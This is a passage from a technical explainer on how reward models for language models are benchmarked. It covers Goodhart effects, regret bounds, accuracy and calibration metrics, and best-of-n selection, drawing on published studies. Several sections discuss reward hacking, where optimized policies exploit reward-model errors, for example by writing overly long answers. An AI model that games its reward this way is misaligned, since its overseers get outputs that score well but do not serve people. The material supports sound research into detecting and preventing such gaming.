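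Normally distributed noise alone can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise in their reward models had a different shape or another Goodhart effect was involved. They thought the extremal effect was mainly responsible for the fall, and so for β. They had seen this effect in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

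However, the distribution of a reward model's errors can be enough to mislead a policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how selecting only the options with the highest measured value affects a goal. In its main results, the error is independent of the goal, and the effect depends on how common very large errors are.

A good answer needs less luck than a bad one to score above a high threshold. How much this advantage is worth as the threshold rises depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, the advantage keeps growing, so stricter selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, which have a thicker tail, it stays constant, and if quality has an upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers levels off. With power-law errors, where huge mistakes are much more common, the advantage shrinks to nothing.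 The selected answers first get better and then fall back to the average of unselected ones, because selection then depends almost entirely on luck. In the example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, this happens even though the measure and the goal have a correlation above 0.99999 before selection.

When a reward model's errors have a thick tail, keeping too small a share of the top-scoring answers may start to do harm. If scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, the estimated minimum share is about half. At 0.99, it is about 14%. Keeping only the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995, and nobody gets near that with human preferences. If the quality of answers also has a thick tail, the limits are much less strict, because some answers are good enough to reach the top on merit.

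A reward model can mislead a policy more severely if the size of its errors depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the selected option falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality, and classifies Goodhart effects by their strength.

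El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Over 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The best version had a real satisfaction of 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure had only 986. Under the normal-noise model, a correlation of 0.8 would have achieved 80% of the possible gain. The simulation is a toy model, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat it as strong evidence about real systems.

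### Regret, and distances that bound it

A developer would ideally have a test of the reward model that guarantees a good policy. The usual way to express such a guarantee is regret, the gold reward lost by optimizing the reward model instead of gold itself. Wen and colleagues define it as

regret = (best − achieved) / (best − worst)

where best and worst are the highest and lowest gold rewards that any policy could get within the same limit on KL divergence. A regret of 0 is the best possible result and 1 is the worst. Accuracy alone can't guarantee a low regret. With no limit on KL divergence, optimizing T fully gives a regret of 1. So does the reward model that overrates one answer in 1,000, if the flawed answers are the worst ones, even though its accuracy could be 99.8%.

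*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposed EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that doesn't require training a policy. EPIC removes differences that can't change which policy is best, then calculates the distance from the Pearson correlation between the two functions. The correlation uses more information than accuracy does. If S and T score their ten answers from 1 to 10, S has a correlation of 0.67 with gold and T only 0.45, because T's one mistake is so large.

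"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" proves that if two reward functions are close in EPIC distance, a policy that is optimal for one has low regret under the other. In its experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments, which is very close to what people want from a reward model benchmark.

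*STARC* (2023) argues that this guarantee covers the wrong kind of regret. Losing one point of reward matters little if the best and worst policies differ by 100 points, but it is the largest possible loss if they differ by only one. Regret should therefore be measured relative to that difference, and *STARC* proves that EPIC doesn't bound this relative regret. A large EPIC distance doesn't show that a reward model is dangerous either, because it sets no minimum on the worst-case regret. *STARC* proposes its own family of distances, which, according to Wen and colleagues, also come with regret bounds for optimal policies.

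Neither distance is easy to use on a language model because, as Wen and colleagues point out, such methods assume access to the gold reward. Nobody has a function that returns the true value people place on an answer, and votes only show which of two answers someone preferred. A developer could use a larger reward model as gold, but any guarantee would then apply to that model's scores and not to people's preferences.

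Even with a perfect gold reward, a developer could not score every possible answer and would have to estimate the reward model's distance from the gold reward using a sample. If one answer in a million has a flaw that the reward model scores highly, a sample of 10,000 answers will miss the flaw 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning might still find it, and a policy that wrote only such answers could have a KL divergence of just 13.8 nats from its starting point.

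## Choosing a metric: pairwise accuracy, best-of-k, margins and calibration

Several statistics can summarize a reward model's scores on a sample of labelled answers, and the reward model that is best by one statistic may not be best by another. In this invented example, one reward model has scored four answers to each of two prompts. The answers are listed from best to worst by true quality.

| | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
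| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | A: 4 | B: 3 | C: 1 | D: 0 |
| Prompt 2 | E: 7 | F: 6 | G: 8 | H: 5 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Pairing each right answer with each wrong answer to the same prompt gives eight pairs. The reward model orders six of them correctly, or 75%, because it wrongly scores G above E and F. If the test also includes pairs such as A against B and C against D, it gets 10 of 12, or 83%. The same scores can therefore give different accuracies, depending on which pairs the tester picks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of pairs, and warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead if the benchmark's prompts and answers differ substantially from those in training.

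Best-of-k accuracy is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring of k answers is right. In the example, k is 4 and the accuracy is 50%, because one top-scoring answer (A) is right and the other (G) is wrong. Judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 need a rule for ties. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give such a judge half a point if the right answer ties for first with one wrong answer, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie.

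A best-of-k curve shows how often the selected answer is right as k grows. For each k, the tester averages over random draws of k answers.

| Answers drawn (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Perfect selection | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Frick and colleagues drew such curves up to k = 32 and summarized them in several ways. The maximum is the highest point on the curve, here 0.67, and the end score is the value at the largest k, here 0.50. An end score below the maximum is a sign of overoptimization. In their tests, many reward models' curves turned down like this on coding problems. They also calculated the average squared error between the correctness of the selected answer and that of the best available answer.

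The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Unlike pairwise accuracy, it can compare answers to different prompts. Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the example, prompt 1 becomes 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 and prompt 2 becomes 0.67, 0.33, 1, 0. Of the 16 combinations of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 12 and ties in one, so the ROC AUC is 0.78. Without rescaling, it would be 0.63.

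Rank correlation uses the full order of the answers, including the order among the right ones. Kendall correlation is 1 for prompt 1 and 0.33 for prompt 2, where two of the six pairs are in the wrong order. The average Kendall correlation is 0.67, and the average Spearman correlation is 0.70.

The reward margin is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. Over the eight pairs of right and wrong answers, the average margin is 3 points for prompt 1 and 0 for prompt 2. A tester can't compare average margins between reward models without adjusting for scale, because doubling all the scores doubles the margin.

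Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a reward model's confidence is justified. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 2 means 88% confidence that the higher-scoring answer is better, so a well-calibrated reward model should be right on about 88% of the pairs with that margin. Testers usually sort the pairs into bins by margin, then compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

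ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, five of the eight pairs have a margin of 1 or 2. The average confidence on these is 82%, but only 60% are in the right order. The other three pairs have a margin of 3 or 4. Their average confidence is 96%, and all three are in the right order. The ECE is 5/8 × 0.22 + 3/8 × 0.04 = 0.15.

### When several answers are equally good

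These metrics give no credit for treating equally good answers equally. RewardBench 2 tests this in its Ties domain, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The Ties score is a weighted combination of two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and right answers must beat wrong ones by more than the right answers differ among themselves.

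Suppose one reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.4 and the wrong answer brown 3.0. The right answers differ by at most 0.6, and the lowest of them scores 1.4 above brown, so the reward model meets both conditions. A second reward model gives the same scores, except 7.0 for red. It still puts every right answer above brown, but the right answers differ by up to 2.6, which is more than the 1.4 between blue and brown, so it fails the condition on margins.

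This failure could matter in training. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the second reward model's average score would be 4.75. Green and blue would both score below that, so training would make them less likely even though they are right, and the policy would learn to say red every time. Malik and colleagues included the margin condition so that the push toward right answers would outweigh the push toward less variety among them.

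Scores on Ties are less closely related to best-of-n results than scores on most of RewardBench 2's other domains. Malik and colleagues point out that none of their downstream tasks directly tests the skill Ties measures. That skill also matters little in best-of-n, because a user who sees only one answer doesn't care which of the right answers it is.

### Ten reward models, each in turn as gold

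Wen and colleagues tested how well many of these metrics predict the result of optimizing a policy. They combined eight public preference datasets into 112,400 pairs and trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

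In this setup, a reward model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the current gold model about pairs of answers from RewardBench. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimized it against each reward model on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts, using best-of-n with n = 1,280 and PPO with no KL penalty. They measured the result like this:

normalised drop ratio = (gold score with the substitute − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − starting gold score)

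Wen and colleagues measure "regret" as the gain in gold score from optimizing a substitute reward model, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself. If the gold score starts at 2 and reaches 4.1 with the substitute and 5 with the gold model, the ratio is 0.7. The name "regret" is misleading, because higher is better. A ratio of 1 means that the substitute worked as well as the gold model, 0 means that it achieved no gain, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse. A positive correlation between accuracy and "regret" in their results therefore means that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies.

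| Match between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. For each gold model, the reciprocal rank is 1 if that choice gives the best of the nine results, 1/2 if it gives the second best, and so on. Picking at random would average 0.31. Accuracy is useful, but the most accurate reward model often doesn't produce the best policy.

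The PPO correlations are rather uncertain because the 90 combinations involve only ten reward models and so are far from independent. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with different KL penalties, using the same reward models. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation in these runs was only 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. It was 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. Wen and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and so more predictable. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38 as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.10, so choosing the single best reward model became less reliable.

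### Which metric, answers and prompts to use

To compare metrics, Wen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, had the gold model score them, and measured how well each metric predicted the drop ratio. This table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Metric | Answers per prompt | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise accuracy | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
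| Best-of-5 gain | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kendall correlation | 5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ξ correlation | 5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Expected calibration error | 5 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Best-of-5 gain is the improvement in gold score from picking the answer the reward model scores highest out of five, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The ξ correlation is a newer rank statistic that measures how much the reward model's ranks jump from one answer to the next when the answers are sorted by gold score.

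Apart from expected calibration error (ECE), the choice of metric hardly matters here. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raises the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.05. With two answers, sampling different answers alone changed the correlation by about 0.04.

Labeling five answers also takes more work. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. They also simulated annotators who sort the answers by comparing two at a time and sometimes make mistakes. For the same number of comparisons, extra answers per prompt still helped predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

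The quality of the answers in a test pair also affects how well accuracy predicts results. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built tests from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when the chosen answer came from the middle and the rejected one from lower down. It predicted PPO results better when the chosen answer came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. They attribute this to the strength of the optimization: PPO moves the policy toward high-quality answers, so the reward model has to tell good answers from mediocre ones. That makes sense for PPO, but it's less clear why the middle should matter more for best-of-1,280, which also selects strongly.

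Testing on the policy's own answers didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the outcome. For PPO, accuracy on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a correlation of 0.65 with the outcome, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original answers, which came from many models. For best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64 with Llama's answers and 0.75 with the original ones. This doesn't rule out the warning in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, because RewardBench's pairs also differed in being carefully selected, and because PPO changes the policy's answers during training.

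The subject of the prompts can matter more than any of this. In best-of-n, results on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on math, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code and 0.29 with accuracy on chat. Accuracy on code was the best predictor of results on code, at 0.72. But matching the category didn't always work best. Accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section predicted results on ordinary chat prompts better than accuracy on those prompts did, perhaps because the easy chat pairs hardly separate the reward models. In PPO, accuracy on math correlated at just 0.15 with results on math. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other when a policy trains on them together.

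They also had GPT-4o replace some of the test prompts with reworded versions or with new prompts in the same category. The PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts rose, while the best-of-n correlation was less affected. A developer who measures accuracy on one set of prompts and trains on another should expect the benchmark to be less predictive than these figures suggest.

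The experiment's main limitation is that its ten reward models differ only in label noise, so they are more alike than those on a real leaderboard. All ten may share a bias, for example toward long answers. If they do, the gold models have it too, and the bias counts as good judgement in the experiment. Most of the gold models were also trained on partly flipped labels.

Wen and colleagues also tested other differences between reward models, but only with best-of-n. They trained one series of reward models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and another on growing portions of the data. The correlation was much lower in the series that varied the data, possibly because those reward models were too similar to tell apart. They also compared various public reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with GPT-4o's grades for the best-of-32 answers those models selected on MT-Bench. The relationship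 was positive, but reward models with similar accuracy gave noticeably different results.

### Why calibration predicts so little about training

A developer can change a reward model's calibration without changing any of its preferences. With the same two bins of pairs, halving all the scores in the example would lower the ECE from 0.15 to 0.12, and doubling them would raise it to 0.21. Neither change would affect pairwise accuracy, best-of-k accuracy, the area under the ROC curve or the rank correlations. Best-of-n would select the same answers, and GRPO with the usual division by the standard deviation would calculate the same advantages. The scale of the scores can still matter in PPO because of the KL penalty, but Wen and colleagues set the penalty to 0 in their main experiment.

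A useless reward model can also be perfectly calibrated. If it gives random scores that differ by tiny amounts, its confidence will be about 50% on every pair and it will be right half the time, so its ECE will be close to 0. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it improves only if the reward model is confident on pairs it gets right. Random scores like these get 0.25, while the reward model in the example gets 0.18 (lower is better).

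*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software engineering agents, argues that calibration should matter in reinforcement learning. It considers scores that represent the probability that an attempted solution is correct. If solutions scored 0.7 succeed only 40% of the time, they receive 0.3 too much reward on average. Because the reward scales the policy update, this error can push training in the wrong direction and make the updates noisier. By the same reasoning, a calibrated score should introduce no systematic bias.

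The second half of that argument also assumes that the errors remaining at a given score are unrelated to the kind of solution. Otherwise, calibrated scores can give biased updates. Suppose half of all solutions succeed and the reward model scores every solution 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the average update is zero, while the true outcomes would have given a nonzero one. Reinforcement learning also depends on how much scores vary across the policy's own answers, and calibration doesn't guarantee that variation.

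Recent experiments that measure both calibration and training results are consistent with a limited role for calibration. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares a new reward with an ordinary one as each is used to train a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B. Both rewards come from judges built on the same model. Over the 25,600 answers in each run, the new reward had an ECE of 0.074, against 0.141 for the ordinary one. The new reward stayed calibrated as the policy changed, and its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting it. But the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy. In some groups of answers, neither reward gave the policy much to learn from.

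*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied preference data in which several people labelled each pair. If three of four annotators prefer an answer, a reward model can learn from the 75% (a soft label) or from the majority verdict (a hard label). A margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, fits the soft label best. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the reward model learns to treat a contested preference as a certain one. Fang and colleagues confirmed that soft labels gave smaller margins.

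They also trained Gaussian reward models, which predict a score and its uncertainty, and improved them with rough quality labels for single answers. The table compares four of their reward models on RewardBench and on the human votes collected by Frick and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | Human-vote accuracy | Human-vote Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
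| Soft labels | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Hard labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| Gaussian with quality labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 0.180 | 56.3% | 0.244 |

The first three performed similarly in best-of-n. In PPO, however, the gold score soon fell with the hard-label and plain Gaussian models, but not with the soft-label one. Of these three, the soft-label model scored best on the human votes by both accuracy and Brier score, but not on RewardBench by either metric, so the choice of test data mattered more than the choice of metric. But the human votes did not predict the result for the fourth model, which did well in PPO despite having the lowest accuracy on them. These experiments used a policy with only 1 billion parameters and a single gold reward model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

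The effect of calibration would also be hard to separate from that of accuracy on a public leaderboard. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out Ties, by turning each set of four scores into probabilities that each answer is the best. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, though calibration tracked the leaderboard score imperfectly. If the better-calibrated models produced better policies, their accuracy could be the reason.

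### Where calibration is useful

Calibration matters more when a developer uses the size of the scores, not just their order, such as when filtering for pairs on which the reward model is confident. In the example, keeping the pairs with a margin of at least 3 would leave three of the eight, all in the right order. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real users' conversations, reports that keeping only pairs with a margin of at least 0.2 raised accuracy to 87% and retained about half the pairs.

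Filtering works as long as larger margins go with higher accuracy, even if the stated probabilities are wrong. But a developer needs accurate probabilities to choose a threshold for a target accuracy without checking it on labelled data. *WildReward* reports an average gap of under 3% between confidence and accuracy, after fitting the conversion from scores to confidence on half of the test data.

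Good calibration on pairs doesn't ensure that a threshold will work on single answers. In the example, a rule that accepts every answer scoring above 4.5 would accept all four answers to prompt 2, including the wrong ones, and reject even the right answers to prompt 1. Subtracting 4 from every score for prompt 2 would help, but it wouldn't change the ECE, which depends only on score differences within a prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) found a related problem in a reward model trained on helpfulness data, using a different sense of calibration: an answer's score should match its rank among the policy's answers to the same prompt. With 100 answers to each of ten prompts, the relation between score and rank differed between prompts, so the same threshold could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another.

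An estimate of uncertainty can also improve selection. Fang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from each answer's predicted score before picking the highest, which favours answers whose scores the reward model is surer of. In best-of-n with their improved Gaussian models, a larger deduction gave better gold scores.

Scale matters again when a developer combines a reward model with other rewards. Suppose the developer deducts 1.5 points from any answer that exceeds a length limit, and answer A in the example is too long. Its score falls from 4 to 2.5, below B's 3. If the reward model had produced scores twice as large, A would still win by 6.5 to 6. If the reward model is calibrated, the developer can interpret the deduction as a probability. A 1.5-point margin corresponds to a preference of 82%, so a long answer beats one within the limit only if the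 reward model gives it more than an 82% chance of being better.

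## Selecting answers by best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the use of a reward model that most resembles a benchmark. The reward model has to rank the right answer first out of four on most of RewardBench 2, and a good answer first out of 16 in best-of-16 sampling.

RewardBench 2 differs from best-of-n sampling mainly in where the answers come from. A typical RewardBench 2 question has one right answer and three wrong ones, often written by different models. In best-of-n, one policy writes all the answers, and any number of them may be right. Malik and colleagues built their Factuality domain both ways, with four answers from a mix of models or four from a single model. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85.

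Mixing answers from different models can still distort a test slightly. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model, or a close relative of it, a little higher than other reward models do. In a mixed set, that preference can decide which answer ranks first. It matters less in best-of-n sampling, where all the answers come from the same policy.

Best-of-n also stays close to the policy's normal behaviour. For n = 16, the KL divergence from the original policy is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, when the answers all get different scores. It is 0 if the policy writes the same answer 16 times, because selection then changes nothing. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, and a KL divergence of 5 would take about 402 answers per prompt. PPO has no such limit, so a benchmark made of ordinary model answers is more likely to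 predict the results of best-of-n than those of PPO.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of this prediction. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that Ai2 had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K and MATH (math), HumanEval+ (code), BBH (reasoning), PopQA (facts), IFEval (precise instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). For each prompt, each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest, and Malik and colleagues graded only those answers. Across the reward models, the average grade of the selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

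Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most strongly with the results. Math scores predicted selection on the math and coding evaluations especially well. Focus scores were weaker predictors, but none of the seven evaluations directly tests the skill that Focus measures. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict and had less in common with results on the other evaluations.

The 0.87 correlation may be due in large part to the range of reward models. Malik and colleagues published individual results for 17 reward models they trained themselves, including three they deliberately spoiled by flipping preference labels. The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from those results, with and without the spoiled models.

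| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16, all 17 | Without the 3 spoiled models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Frick and colleagues, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Frick and colleagues, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |

All five benchmarks look excellent only when the spoiled models are included, and a reward model that scores 6 out of 100 is easy to rule out without a benchmark. The second column is too uncertain to rank the benchmarks. With 14 reward models, the 95% interval for RewardBench 2's 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The correctness benchmark also has an advantage because it includes questions from MATH and IFEval, two of the evaluations it is used to predict.

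Some benchmarks resemble best-of-n more closely because they give the reward model more than two answers per prompt, but this format has no obvious benefit here. Examples are RewardBench 2, Frick and colleagues' correctness tests, and RMB, a 2024 benchmark labeled by a language-model judge. RM-Bench and the human votes use only pairs, and both match the best-of-16 results at least as well as RewardBench 2 does. Wen and colleagues likewise found little difference between pairwise accuracy and a best-of-5 metric.

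A benchmark's coverage may matter more. Two of the 14 reward models were trained only on Skywork's preference data. They score 66 to 67 on RewardBench 2 but average only 49 to 50 in best-of-16. Four others, built from the same base model but trained on Ai2's Tulu preference data, score about 59 to 60 on RewardBench 2 and average 51 to 54 in best-of-16. A developer choosing between the two groups by total RewardBench 2 score would pick the one that does worse in best-of-16.

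The domain scores may explain this. With this base model, the best reward model trained on Skywork data alone gets 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the best one trained on Tulu data alone gets 71.3 and 74.3. Skywork's data raises the total mostly by raising Focus, which is a poor predictor of results on the seven evaluations, and it lowers Factuality, the best predictor. Someone who wants to select factual or mathematical answers should probably look at the Factuality and Math scores before the total.

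### When the policy is already good

Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger policies, the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct, but dropped them because too many of the 16 answers were right. A prompt tests a reward model only if some of the answers are right and others are wrong, because otherwise it makes no difference which one the model picks.

Suppose one reward model picks a right answer 80% of the time from mixed sets, which contain both right and wrong answers, and another does so 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If 600 of 1,000 prompts have mixed sets, the better reward model should get 60 more prompts right, with a margin of error of about 29. If only 100 prompts have mixed sets, it should get 10 more right, with a margin of error of about 12, so the difference is too small to show reliably which model is better.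 Malik and colleagues saw a sign of this problem with the stronger policies, whose results on different evaluations no longer correlated.

The 0.87 therefore describes selection for a fairly weak policy on tasks it often fails. Current models would get nearly all of GSM8K right without any selection, so the choice of reward model would hardly matter there. It would matter on harder prompts, but the wrong answers would also be harder to spot. The wrong answers in RewardBench 2 come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and a reward model that does well on those may still miss the mistakes of a much stronger policy.

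On very hard prompts, by contrast, often none of the sampled answers is right. A policy with a 1% chance of answering each prompt correctly will produce at least one right answer in 16 attempts on only 15% of prompts. Even a perfect reward model can't select a right answer on the other 85%.

### Selecting for one person's preferences

There is much less evidence for cases where the best answer depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators scored the answers that followed the list 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's wishes, and the others about 1.5. The others still scored 4.3 or more for factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

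For best-of-16, Ma and colleagues used a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so that any improvement would come from the reward model rather than the policy's own ability. A larger Qwen model then judged the selected answers against each person's list. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16, compared with 0.09 for each of two older sets of personalized preferences.

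Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but they tested only six reward models. A random ordering of six models would still reach a Spearman correlation of 0.26 or more about a third of the time. They defend the ranking because each accuracy comes from hundreds of pairs, which makes it fairly precise but doesn't make up for having so few reward models. Five of the six also score between 66% and 71% over the whole benchmark, and two of them are practically tied.

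Another of their metrics, NDCG, gives more weight to getting the top of the ranking right. The benchmark scored 0.92 out of 1 on it, against 0.66 and 0.70 for the older sets. This is better evidence that the benchmark can be used to find a good reward model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the same lists of wishes define both the benchmark's right answers and the best-of-16 grades, while the older sets were built on different criteria.

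### When the set of answers decides

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the benchmark scores of reward models for images did not predict best-of-n results. They built their reward models by adding a probe, a very small scoring layer, to Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text. They trained the probes to score a real image caption above a copy with a mistake in it, such as a red fence changed to blue. They then used the probes for best-of-16 selection on captions and on questions about images.

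On two benchmarks of image questions, MathVista and MMMU, the probes did worse than majority vote, which simply picks the most common of the 16 answers. Majority vote was ahead by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On 500 hard questions that Claude had written about photographs, the result depended on which policy had produced the answers:

| Selection method | Accuracy with the 2B policy | Accuracy with the 8B policy |
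| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Untrained model's probabilities | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 2B probe | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B probe | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect selection | 94.0% | 88.4% |

On average, 85% of the 8B policy's 16 answers to a question agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on about a third of the questions. Voting hardly helped, so choosing answers with a signal from almost any other model was an improvement. The method in the third row involves no reward model training and picks the answer to which the original 2B model assigns the highest probability. The 2B probe did not do significantly better.

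The 8B probe scored slightly higher than the 2B probe (68.2% against 66.9%) on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers about images. It was also better at selecting answers from the 2B policy, but it was 3.6 points worse at selecting answers from the 8B policy. That 3.6-point gap is 18 questions out of 500, from a single run. Li and colleagues conclude that the set of answers determines how much selection helps, and that a benchmark doesn't measure this.

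The 8B probe failed more clearly on captions. With each policy and both sets of caption prompts, the captions it selected mentioned nonexistent objects slightly more often than the caption the policy would normally give. For the 2B policy on the first set of prompts, the rate was 37.6% for the probe's selections and 34.6% for the policy's normal captions. Perfect selection would have reduced it to 6.6%, so there were better captions among the samples. The probe could nearly always tell a caption from a copy with one planted mistake, but this didn't help it find the most truthful of 16 captions the policy had generated.

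Li and colleagues then trained a probe on the policies' own answers, using automatic checks to label them right or wrong. This probe reduced the rate of captions with nonexistent objects to 31.2% in the same test, and by an average of 5.1 points across all four caption tests. But its VL-RewardBench score was 61.5%, well below those of the probes that had failed. The improvement may be narrower than it looks, because the check that labelled the training captions also graded the results.

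These findings are compatible with the 0.87 correlation from Malik and colleagues. That figure covers 113 reward models with a wide range of scores, while Li and colleagues compared a handful of small probes, several of them close together on the benchmarks. A benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones without showing which of two is better when they score 67% and 68%. With so few probes, Li and colleagues can show only that the order can reverse, not that there is no correlation in general.

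Li and colleagues advise testing how well a reward model selects from the answers of the policy in question. This is practical for best-of-n because the policy generates one set of answers, and every candidate reward model can score that set without any training. Most of the work is determining which answers are right. Answers in math and code are easy to check, but other answers may need people to judge them.

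### Judges as selectors

A language-model judge can also select answers. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result for judges that looks much better than their own for probes. Judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation above 0.9 with best-of-n accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, possibly because a judge that can work out the answer to a hard question does well on both tests. As with reward models, a few very weak judges could also raise the correlation.

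Using a judge to select from many answers can result in ties or require many comparisons. If the judge rates 16 answers from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, at least seven of them must share a rating with another answer, and two or more may well tie for the highest. Comparing answers two at a time avoids ties, but a knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 in both orders.

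A tournament also gives the judge several chances to eliminate the right answer. Suppose only one of the 16 answers is right and the judge prefers it to any wrong answer 90% of the time. The right answer must win four rounds, so if the judge's mistakes are independent, it wins the tournament 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. If half the answers are right, a mistake often does no harm because other right answers remain. The same pairwise accuracy can therefore give quite different results with different policies.

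### Large n

A reward model that works well at n = 16 may fail when it chooses from hundreds of answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary reward models with a new kind that builds its score from a small number of non-negative factors. The paper reports that as the KL divergence of best-of-n grew, the ordinary model's scores diverged from the gold reward, while the new model's scores continued to track it.

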